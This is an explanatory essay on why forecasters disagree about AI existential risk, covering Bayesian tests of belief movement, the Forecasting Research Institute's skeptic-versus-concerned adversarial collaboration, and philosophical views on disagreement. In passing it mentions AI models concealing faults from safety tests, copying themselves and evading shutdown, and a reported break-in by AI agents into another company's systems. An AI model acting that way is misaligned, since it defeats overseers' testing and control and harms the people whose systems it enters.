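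Suppose a person starts at 50%, goes to 80%, and then swings six times between 80% and 20%. Her movement is 0.09 + 6 × 0.36 = 2.25, although her initial uncertainty was only 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of moving more than about 2.07, and they think the true limit is nearer 1.31. A single record can therefore show too much movement for a Bayesian, but it can't show too little, because some Bayesians nearly always move in tiny steps.

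Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data. A ratio of 1 means that movement equalled the fall in uncertainty.

| Source of the probabilities | Size of the data set | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer forecasters on geopolitics, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that predicts baseball games | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
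| Betfair, a betting market on sports | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

The forecasters' credences moved 20% too much. Careless reporting probably doesn't explain this, because at a credence of 50% their answers would need random errors of about 13 percentage points to produce that much excess movement. Excess movement was also fairly stable within individuals. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between their excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71.

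This result fits poorly with the usual account of bias. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, overreacting to evidence or neglecting one's prior causes too much movement, while underreacting and strong confirmation bias cause too little. If stubbornness were these forecasters' main fault, their ratio should have been below 1.

However, the test can't detect selective reading, because someone who ignores half the evidence but updates properly on the rest will pass. It also barely detects a bad prior. And the formula holds by the person's *own* expectations, so it should hold in fact only if those are roughly right. A coherent person who overestimates how informative the news is will change her beliefs too much. Failing the test therefore shows that someone updates badly or misjudges the evidence, but not which.

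The test can also mislead researchers about Dorst's theory. Any step that starts from a credence of exactly 50% passes automatically, because 2p − 1 is then zero. In a word search, Haley's average credence rises from 50% to 58%, yet she passes because her movement and her fall in uncertainty both average 0.083. If someone then reveals the answers, her total movement averages 0.17 instead of the required 0.25. A researcher might diagnose confirmation bias from this shortfall, although Haley's credences were more accurate than a standard Bayesian's.

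### Foreseeable shifts

A third test checks Reflection itself, by measuring whether people can foresee the average change in their own opinions. Dorst cites a study in which 30.3% of college students became more liberal and 16.8% became more conservative. He points out that these figures don't prove the average change was foreseeable, because a student may reasonably doubt which group she will join, and the rarer shifts could be larger.

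It would be better to ask people at the start. Someone joining an AI safety program could give her current estimate of the probability of catastrophe and the chances that she will later hold various other estimates. If she is at 10% now and the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by those chances, is 15%, she violates Reflection, and no standard Bayesian model fits her. The test has to use this average because a Bayesian can think her estimate is more likely to rise than fall, as long as the possible falls are large enough to balance the rises.

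A before-and-after comparison of a whole group's estimates is weaker evidence. One surprising AI model could raise everyone's estimate at once, so a thousand forecasters who moved together may count as little more than one observation. An onlooker may also have predicted the shift using information the forecasters lacked.

Under Dorst's theory, some predictable shifts in opinion are rational, so finding one wouldn't refute it. But a predictable shift wouldn't be rational under the theory if the evidence was unambiguous, or if the shift could be expected to make people less accurate on the questions they should care about.

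### Changing the ambiguity or the reward

Experimenters can also change the conditions that a theory relies on. Dorst tried to vary ambiguity this way by comparing word searches with urns. A test closer to real disputes could have two groups look for flaws in the same arguments, and tell one group after each failed search whether it had missed something. If the drift comes from ambiguity, it should mostly disappear in that group, and Dorst's explanation would fail for that task if the drift stayed the same size. Even if the drift disappeared, it could still have come from people simply misjudging how good they are at searching, since feedback helps with that too.

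Paying people for accuracy can help show whether motives affect their answers. Wishful thinking then costs them money, so a gap that shrinks under payment is evidence that people weren't previously giving their best estimates. But payment also makes people think harder, which could change their answers without any motive being involved. The forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, so it would be useful to test whether the 20% excess persists when forecasters are paid for accuracy.

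### Holding bias explanations to the same standard

Bias explanations can be just as flexible. For example, critics could attribute Amodei's estimate to opposite motives. A bias explanation becomes testable once the critic names the motive and predicts its effect before seeing the data. The table lists the predictions of four explanations.

| Explanation | Updates compared with stated likelihoods | Average shift in opinion | Effect of paying for accuracy |
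| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different background beliefs | They match | Zero, by the person's own expectations | None |
| Ambiguous evidence | They can differ | Towards the side whose evidence is easier to recognize | None, unless people search harder |
| Misjudging the strength of evidence | Too large or too small, whether or not the evidence is welcome | Towards 50% after overreaction, away from it after underreaction | Smaller errors if people take more care |
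| Motivated reasoning | Too large for welcome evidence, too small for unwelcome | Towards the preferred conclusion | A smaller bias |

Gelpí and colleagues tested a bias explanation in a way that could have shown it to be wrong, which is unusual. They modelled a motivated reasoner as someone who thinks of explanations for her preferred conclusion more often than she should, and they registered their approach in advance. In the study where one answer would have raised participants' taxes, the best model without motives made people's answers more than 200 times as probable as any model with motives did. Participants who found the issue most relevant to themselves moved slightly towards the costlier answer, though the researchers had not predicted this. The tax was imaginary, so the result doesn't rule out motivated reasoning where careers and friendships depend on the answer.

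### A question that can't resolve safely until 2100

Before 2100, only a catastrophe can settle the question "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?" This is least of a problem for tests that ask people how likely the evidence would be under each answer, because a researcher can compare their updates with those likelihoods without knowing which answer is correct. But nobody can check whether the likelihoods themselves were right.

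Augenblick and Rabin's test is hard to apply here because researchers can observe people only in futures where the catastrophe hasn't happened. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2100 at 20%, thinks the danger is the same every year, and gets no other evidence. After one safe year she should be at 19.8%, and by the end of 2100 at zero. Her total movement would be about 0.0005, while her uncertainty would have fallen by 0.16. She would look far too rigid, but only because the test averages over all futures, including those where the catastrophe happens and her forecast jumps, and nobody can survey those. Researchers needn't wait until 2100, since expected movement should equal the expected fall in uncertainty between any two dates, but a shorter period would still leave out the futures with a catastrophe.

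Augenblick and Rabin's main test is also harder to use when estimates are low. They advise using it only when total movement is at least 3. People who start at 25% would need about 16 independent questions that resolve to reach that total, while people who start at the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would need about 800.

Foreseeable shifts also become harder to interpret, because the forecaster at 20% can be 99.7% sure that her estimate will fall next year without violating Reflection. Dorst's theory requires that a drift make estimates more accurate, but nobody can score these estimates in time to check whether it did. Bets don't solve this problem, since nobody could collect the winnings from a correct bet on human extinction.

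Researchers could instead apply all four tests to cruxes that resolve within a few years, such as whether testers will find a fault deliberately trained into a model. They would have to assume that people reason about catastrophe the same way they reason about the cruxes. Excess movement in forecasts was stable from one half of the year to the next, which gives that assumption some support, but those forecasts were all about geopolitics, and the forecasters eventually learned whether they had been right.

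## What happened when the two sides shared evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought skeptical and worried forecasters together and recorded whether they came to agree. In the first attempt, the 2022 tournament, participants debated in teams and could win money for accuracy. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organizers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' judgement would together produce good estimates that both groups accepted. On AI, neither group persuaded the other much.

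Critics blamed the format, because AI was one of many topics and some of the superforecasters may have barely encountered the arguments for worrying about it. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The search for these concerned participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

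The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI that took power but left most people alive and productive would not count.

Participants argued on a private forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person tried to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics also had extra reading on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists, so they probably saw more of the concerned side's case than the concerned participants saw of theirs.

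| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants' median | 25% | 20% |
| Gap between medians (percentage points) | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap between medians (natural log odds) | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Skeptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants' mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups converged slightly, but their disagreement persisted. The gap between their median forecasts shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only 8% in log odds. The concerned group's median initially implied odds of catastrophe 333 times as high as the skeptical group's, and by the end 208 times as high. The ratio changed even less when calculated from means, falling from 73 to 68.

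Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The debate probably caused little of this modest movement. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six who became less worried cited the reaction of policymakers and the public. The study had no comparison group of non-participants, so nobody can say how far the estimates would have moved without the debate.

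The small change in log odds is roughly what one would expect if the groups started far apart and then interpreted the shared arguments similarly, or if neither group learned much from them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides disagree. When asked afterwards for the three best arguments on each side, the groups gave similar lists. Both said, for example, that the skeptics' case rests on the number of steps needed for extinction, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics never mentioned the argument that *survival* might also require many things to go right. But only one concerned participant seems to have made that argument in the survey. Still, participants could have listed the other side's arguments accurately without seeing why anyone finds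 them convincing.

Small changes of mind may be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about their own collaborations. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### How much one crux could settle

The project's main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 questions and made forecasts on the most promising. For each, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was.

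The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (percentage points) |
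| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a "no" | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The pair's gap in percentage points would widen after a "yes" and narrow after a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's estimates of the chance of a "yes" into one figure, 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. By the researchers' own measure, which uses logarithmic scores, the reduction is about 5%.

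Reflection requires Yael to expect no average change in Yael's own estimate. By Yael's figures, the expected estimate after METR's finding is 31.5% × 30.5% + 68.5% × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as Yael's current estimate. The expected reduction in the gap comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that a "yes" is less likely. In effect, it measures how much of their disagreement about catastrophe comes from their disagreement about what METR will find. For this pair, very little does, and most of the gap would remain whatever METR found.

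Low estimates also limit what a skeptic can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or higher, so it would be unreasonable to ask skeptics to name a likely event that would greatly alarm them.

Participants did name some unlikely events that would bring the two sides closer. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes" on the METR question, and to 1.3% if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median concerned participant would still be at 25% after a "yes" on the METR question. The odds implied by the two medians would then differ by a factor of 33 instead of 333, which is far more convergence than the project produced. But the METR question adds little to the expected convergence, because the median skeptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance.

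### Different cruxes and different authorities

The questions most informative to one group were mostly different from those most informative to the other. The table gives two of these questions for each group, with that group's median answers. The medians in a row may come from different people.

| Group and question (by 2030) | Chance of "yes" | Estimate of catastrophe after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
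| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned: at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Concerned: two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Skeptics: superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Skeptics: top superforecasters are over 90% confident that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

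Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the alignment researchers' opinions said a change in those opinions would make no difference. The concerned participants were more open to the other side's authorities. Their median estimate was 28% if superforecasters became more worried and 17% if they didn't.

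This pattern fits models in which people discount sources who disagree with them, but it could also come from group loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new information.

Some questions would push the groups apart. One was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. If they did not, concerned participants would become more worried, while most skeptics would not change their views. For one typical pair, learning the answer would increase the expected disagreement by about 10%.

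Participants most clearly read the same evidence in opposite ways when asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Some thought this would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. This disagreement didn't follow the division between the two groups.

| If growth exceeds 15% in a year | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
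| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe more likely | 5 | 5 |
| No effect | 4 | 0 |
| Catastrophe less likely | 2 | 6 |

So background beliefs can reverse the meaning of evidence about AI, much as they did for Ruth and Dan. But here they would mostly have caused disagreement within each group. The groups differed far more about whether such growth would happen, with median probabilities of 2% for skeptics and 43% for concerned participants.

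The median participant in each group said that their estimate wouldn't change if the US economy grew by 4% a year, if the government required safety tests, or if AI became a partisan issue. These were ten-minute forecasts, and the wording of the questions may explain some of these answers.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups gave nearly the same probability that AI would be able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The skeptics' median was 90% and the concerned participants' was 88%. They also gave similar answers when asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in people's reported well-being.

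| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics expected a long delay between AI that is good at most mental work and AI that can take control of the physical world. But the near-agreement also depends on including outcomes milder than extinction, so it doesn't show that the groups would agree about extinction over a longer period. Skeptics put the chance that an AI would intentionally cause extinction before 2100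 at 0.02%, while the concerned group put it at 12%, which is 600 times higher.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to broader worldviews. Skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants tended to start from the record of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments could result from their position rather than cause it. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a skeptic can point to history. Asking both groups about an unrelated subject on which the concerned participants expected continuity would help to distinguish these explanations.

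### Whose short-range forecasts were better

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group gave in 2022 with what happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
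| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts' expectations by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, so the true ratio is probably closer to what each result gives alone, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

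This is some evidence against the skeptics' view that dangerous AI will take a long time. It doesn't bear directly on whether such AI would want to harm people or could kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. People's accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks. Trusting the best forecasters therefore can't settle the dispute, at least until more questions resolve in 2030.

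### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

The groups have since moved closer together on AI's likely impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that rated how important AI will be by 2040, once in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

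In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters typically expected slower AI progress than the experts did. In 2026, their median forecast for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' median of 2050.

People can expect more from AI without fearing it. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. The experts also come from many fields, so they don't represent the concerned group of 2023. AI Impacts' latest answers date from December 2024 and are too old to help.

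The skeptics of 2023 had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would move them more than theory. The evidence closest to that came later, in July 2026, when the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. However, the METR question required an evaluator to find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and a break-in alone doesn't establish all three.

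The skeptics' answers from 2023 imply how much such an event should change their estimates. Suppose the incident led a typical skeptic to think a "yes" from METR was 30% likely instead of 1%. The skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe should then rise from about 0.1% to about 0.4% (30% × 1% + 70% × 0.1%). So a survey that found skeptics still well below 1% wouldn't show that they had ignored the evidence. It would be more worrying if they now thought a "yes" much more likely but hadn't changed their estimates of catastrophe at all.

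What the concerned participants should do is less clear. Some had said a "yes" from METR would worry them more because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others had said it would reassure them because people would have caught the problem in time.

The surveys described so far all closed before the disclosure, so they can't show how anyone reacted to it. Neither can a survey of 111 national security practitioners, which ended on July 15, 2026, just before the incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 40% of those surveyed saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more. This could serve as a baseline for a later survey.

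The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of the expert panel, which asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. Repeating that question would also help. Returning to the 22 participants from 2023 would be even better, because they recorded in advance how they would respond to evidence of dangerous abilities.

### Comparing the explanations

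The adversarial collaboration counts most clearly against the idea that the two sides disagree because they have read different things. If that were the main cause, eight weeks of exchanging arguments should have closed much more of the gap. Some of the disagreement could still come from experience that is hard to convey in a forum post, such as years of working with AI models.

Linked premises are a better explanation. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone and how well society would respond, and the concerned group took the more worrying view on each. If a disagreement is spread over several premises, settling one should resolve only a small part of it.

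The observations in the table are suggestive at best, since there were only 22 participants and they were chosen because they disagreed. An empty cell means there is no relevant data on AI risk estimates.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Observations that fit | Observations that don't fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different background beliefs | The two sides read some evidence in opposite ways | Participants disagreed about whether very fast growth would be a good or bad sign | That disagreement ran through both groups, and the groups didn't diverge |
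| Ambiguous evidence | Opinions drift in a foreseeable direction, and drift less when people learn what they missed | | |
| Trust in sources | People respond to their own side's authorities and discount the other side's | Each group's best crux was its own peers changing their minds | Concerned participants would also respond to superforecasters |
| Chosen evidence | Sharing evidence closes much of the gap | | The gap in log odds closed by only 8% |
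| Linked premises | The sides differ in the same direction on several premises, and no single crux settles much | The concerned group was more worried on four main points, and the best crux would close about 5% of the gap | The groups agreed that powerful AI will probably arrive by 2100 |
| Motive and identity | Estimates change with a person's stake or audience, even without new evidence | | |

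## Whether a rational split entitles each side to keep its view

The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration finished with estimates close to the ones they started with. If their disagreement was rational, it is tempting to conclude that they were entitled to do this. The argument has two premises:

1. Each side has responded rationally to its evidence.
2. Someone who has responded rationally to her evidence has no reason to change her estimate.

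So each side may keep its estimate.

The models of polarization show at most that the first premise could be true. The word "rationally" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means only that people update coherently, the second premise would let someone keep their view even if they started out 99.9% sure of catastrophe for no reason. If it also requires a defensible prior, the second premise is more plausible, but no model shows that either side meets that standard.

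Even if both sides meet it, the second premise has a problem. A person now has more evidence than she responded to in the past. She may since have learned that well-informed people disagree with her, or found out something about how she formed her view.

### Dismissing evidence as misleading

One way to hold firm is to disregard new evidence. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* discusses a puzzle about this from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If a claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. So anyone justified in believing the claim seems justified in ignoring whatever counts against it.

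Kelly accepts Gilbert Harman's solution that the new evidence may remove the justification for the belief, in which case the person can't use the belief to dismiss the evidence. Kelly adds that dogmatism would make opinions depend on the order in which evidence arrives. If two equally reliable authorities disagreed, a dogmatist would side with whichever one she happened to consult first, perhaps because its office was closer to her home.

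People can sometimes reasonably reject an argument because of its conclusion alone. Kelly thinks Zeno's contemporaries could reasonably reject his arguments that motion is impossible even if they couldn't find the mistake. But they could see things moving, and neither side has evidence that strong about AI. A skeptic may examine an argument for catastrophe with extra suspicion, and a concerned expert may do the same with a reassuring test result, but neither can dismiss the argument or the result just because of its conclusion.

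### Learning that your scrutiny was selective

Kelly is more sympathetic to people who scrutinize unwelcome evidence closely. In his example, Socrates argues that people have immortal souls, and Cebes doubts it. If Cebes rejects the argument only because he disbelieves its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But if his doubt makes him search harder and he finds a real equivocation, his reason for rejecting the argument is the equivocation, not his doubt, and it is as good as anyone's.

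On this view, a person's evidence includes both the data and the flaws and alternative explanations she knows about. Two people who have read the same studies can therefore be justified in reaching different conclusions. Which flaws they know about may depend on accidents, such as which study they read first, but Kelly doubts that this alone makes their beliefs unreasonable.

But he thinks this changes when a person learns that her scrutiny was selective, because she then knows which way her evidence is probably skewed. He compares her to someone whose only information about a man called Leopold comes from an acquaintance who passes on the bad stories and holds back the good ones. The listener can reasonably have a low opinion of Leopold until she finds out about the filtering, but would then be unreasonable not to adjust it.

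How far to adjust depends on how the stories were selected. Suppose 70% of the stories about Leopold would be bad if he were unpleasant and 30% if he were pleasant, and the listener starts at 50%. Hearing five bad stories would make her 99% confident that he is unpleasant. If she learns that the acquaintance knows hundreds of stories and picked five bad ones, she should return to about 50%, since almost anyone would have five bad stories among hundreds. If the acquaintance knows only twenty and told her every bad one, the other fifteen must be good, and she should be nearly certain that Leopold is pleasant.

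Experts on AI risk rarely know their own filter this well, but they could measure it. Suppose a concerned expert has found serious flaws in seven of ten reassuring papers. She could examine ten alarming papers just as closely, or ask a skeptic to do it. If seven of those are also flawed, her original findings do little to show which side has the better evidence. If only two are, her original conclusion looks much stronger. A skeptic who has found flaws in seven of ten alarming papers should do the same with reassuring ones.

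### Dorst's case for staying put

Dorst thinks people can rationally keep beliefs that they know came from selective scrutiny, partly because the alternatives look bad. It is incoherent to hold a belief while thinking it irrational to hold. And if both sides' beliefs were equally predictable, it is special pleading to say that only the other side's came from irrationality. An explanation that treats both sides as rational would let each think the other is wrong without thinking it foolish.

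After enough word searches, Haley is nearly sure that most of the coins landed heads, and Thomas is nearly sure that most landed tails. Dorst argues that learning they disagree shouldn't change either's opinion much, because both predicted it. They could reduce their disagreement, but not eliminate it, by telling each other which words they found. In political disputes, people can only partly do this, because they can't remember or discuss all the small judgements that shaped their opinions.

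The main objection is that Haley and Thomas know the process leads about half of the people who go through it to a false conclusion. Haley expected to become confident that most of the coins had landed heads, however they had actually landed. If a thousand people did the same searches, each with their own set of coins, nearly all would become confident that most of theirs had landed heads, but only about half would be right. Thomas's opinion does tell Haley little new, but only because she already had a reason to distrust her own confidence.

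Dorst replies that the searcher's original prediction of about half heads can't be a reason to lower her confidence, because she comes to doubt it as the searches go on. This isn't convincing, because counting the words she found would usually confirm the prediction.

Experts on AI risk are in a worse position, because they don't know how large a share of the real flaws they are finding. But a safety researcher who looks for failures and a forecaster who looks for flaws in arguments can each tell which way their views have probably drifted. Both should move their views back somewhat, even though neither can calculate how far.

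### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% on a claim, and each sees an independent piece of evidence. Ann's has a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes her to 80%, and Ben's has a ratio of 1/2, which takes him to 33%. When Ann announces her credence, Ben can work out how strong her evidence was, because he knows where she started and trusts her to update properly. She can do the same with his. Both move to 67% without describing their evidence.

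If Ben had started at 1%, he and Ann could still learn the strength of each other's evidence. But Ann would end up at 67% and Ben at 2%, and neither could learn anything more from the other's credence.

Rational people can therefore go on disagreeing only if one of the theorem's conditions fails. Each model of polarization drops at least one:

| Source of disagreement | Condition that fails |
| --- | --- |
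| Background beliefs (Ruth and Dan) | The same priors |
| Trust in different sources | The same priors about which sources are reliable |
| Chosen evidence (Paul and Rita) | Common knowledge of each other's estimates |
| Ambiguous evidence (Haley and Thomas) | Common knowledge that both have been rational |
| Discounting or forgetting by a rule of thumb | Bayesian updating |

Paul and Rita's disagreement is the easiest to resolve. They started with the same beliefs about a safety test and checked different things. If they told each other their estimates of 30% and 70%, each could work out what the other had ruled out, and both would return to 50%. Dorst says Haley and Thomas's disagreement would also disappear if it were common knowledge between them what their exact opinions were and that both had been rational.

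The participants in the 2023 project argued for eight weeks, so probably little of their remaining disagreement came from not knowing each other's opinions. More likely, they had different priors, or at least one side was reasoning badly or suspected the other of reasoning badly. Aumann's theorem doesn't show whether two people with different priors can both be reasonable.

### Whether one body of evidence can support two estimates

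*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defends permissivism, the view that there is sometimes more than one rational response to the same evidence. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that there is only ever one. If uniqueness is true, there must be an exact number of black ravens that a person has to see before she can rationally believe that all ravens are black, and it is hard to see why that number would be 28 rather than 27.

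Schoenfield attributes such differences to people's epistemic standards, their ways of weighing evidence. A Bayesian's standards are her priors, including her views about how evidence bears on each claim. Each person expects her own standards to lead her to the truth.

Roger White objects that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. If the evidence permits both believing and disbelieving a claim, a person could apparently skip the evidence and randomly take one of two pills, one causing belief and the other disbelief. Schoenfield replies that the person should refuse, because she thinks her own standards are more likely to lead her to the truth than a random pill is. Neither this person nor a defender of uniqueness can justify their standards without relying on those same standards.

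A related worry is that some of what guides our beliefs, such as where we grew up, has no bearing on whether they are true (*Irrelevant Influences*). White's *You just believe that because* (2010) distinguishes the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. Remembering that Tom's baby is called Owen is both a cause of believing that the baby is a boy and a reason to believe it. G. A. Cohen's choice of Oxford over Harvard helped cause his belief in the analytic–synthetic distinction but was no reason to accept it.

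Schoenfield asks why discoveries like Cohen's should worry anyone. Suppose you solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher may have drugged your coffee to distort your reasoning. You should become less confident in your answer. Setting aside your reasoning about the problem, there is a significant chance that the answer is *irrational* and a significant chance that it is *false*, and either could explain why you should be less confident.

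She argues that only the first should count. A perfectly rational person alone in a cave might conclude that God exists, on evidence that also permits atheism. Setting aside his reasoning, he has no grounds to expect that he picked the true option. So if the chance of falsehood were enough to undermine a belief, it would undermine every belief based on evidence that permits more than one view, even without any irrelevant influence, and permissivism would be false. Schoenfield concludes that someone whose religious upbringing gave her rational standards can keep her faith, even if another upbringing would have made her an equally rational atheist.

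She is less sure about Cohen. He formed his view as an adult, so it may conflict with standards he already had, which would make it irrational. Most AI experts also first considered the risk of catastrophe as adults. Someone who became worried in a safety program, or stopped worrying in a forecasting group, should check whether the arguments they accepted there meet the standards they held before joining.

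Permissivism also lets people keep their estimate only if they accept that the opposing estimate is just as rational. It can't defend a skeptic who calls 20% hysterical or a concerned expert who calls 0.1% reckless. Schoenfield also accepts that, among people with rational standards, those whose standards lead them to the truth are lucky. And permissivism doesn't imply that every difference is permissible. Rational people could plausibly differ over 27 or 28 ravens, but that doesn't show that they could differ by a factor of 200 on the probability of catastrophe.

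### When an equal disagrees

Conciliationists think disagreement is itself a reason to revise your view. *Persistent disagreement* lists Richard Feldman, Hilary Kornblith and David Christensen among them. They argue that if someone with the same evidence, training and ability as you reaches the opposite conclusion, this is evidence that your grounds are inadequate.

In Christensen's best-known example, two friends at a restaurant each work out their share of the bill and get different answers. In their many past disagreements, each has been right half the time, so both should become much less confident. Neither can reason that her own answer is correct and her friend must therefore have made the mistake. Christensen and Adam Elga exclude this reasoning by requiring independence, which means each friend must judge how likely the two of them are to be right without relying on the disputed calculation.

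Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defended the opposing, "steadfast" view. If one person has assessed the evidence correctly, another person's mistake about it gives her no reason to change her view. Steadfast philosophers can also object that conciliationists may have to suspend judgement about nearly every important question, a problem Elga calls "spinelessness". Kelly (2010) later took a middle position, in which disagreement usually calls for some change because it is evidence that one may have erred, but the original evidence still counts. As more *independent* equals disagree, their opinions can outweigh the original evidence.

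The steadfast view is hard to apply to AI risk because each side thinks it has assessed the evidence correctly. Independence is also hard to apply. A concerned expert might deny that a skeptic is her equal because she thinks he is also wrong about timelines, alignment and disempowerment, but Independence requires her to set those questions aside because they are part of the dispute. She can still compare things like qualifications, time spent on the question and short-range forecasting records, but neither side is clearly ahead on all of them, so both have some reason to move toward the other's view.

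This doesn't show what estimate they should agree on. The midpoint between the two groups' final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10% in percentage points but 1.7% in log odds. To reach 10%, the concerned expert would halve her estimate, while the skeptic would multiply his by more than 80. Each would have to change their odds by a factor of about 14 to reach 1.7%.

### What each mechanism permits

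If different background beliefs cause the disagreement, the two sides should argue about those beliefs. Ruth and Dan read the same passed test in opposite ways because Ruth was 90% confident that capable models conceal their faults and Dan only 10%. Suppose neither can defend their figure and both move to 50%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.86, which would lower Ruth's estimate of catastrophe from 40% to 36% and Dan's from 5% to 4.3%. So a concerned expert who finds a clean test alarming needs evidence that models conceal faults, while a skeptic who finds it very reassuring needs evidence that they don't, or that testers would notice.

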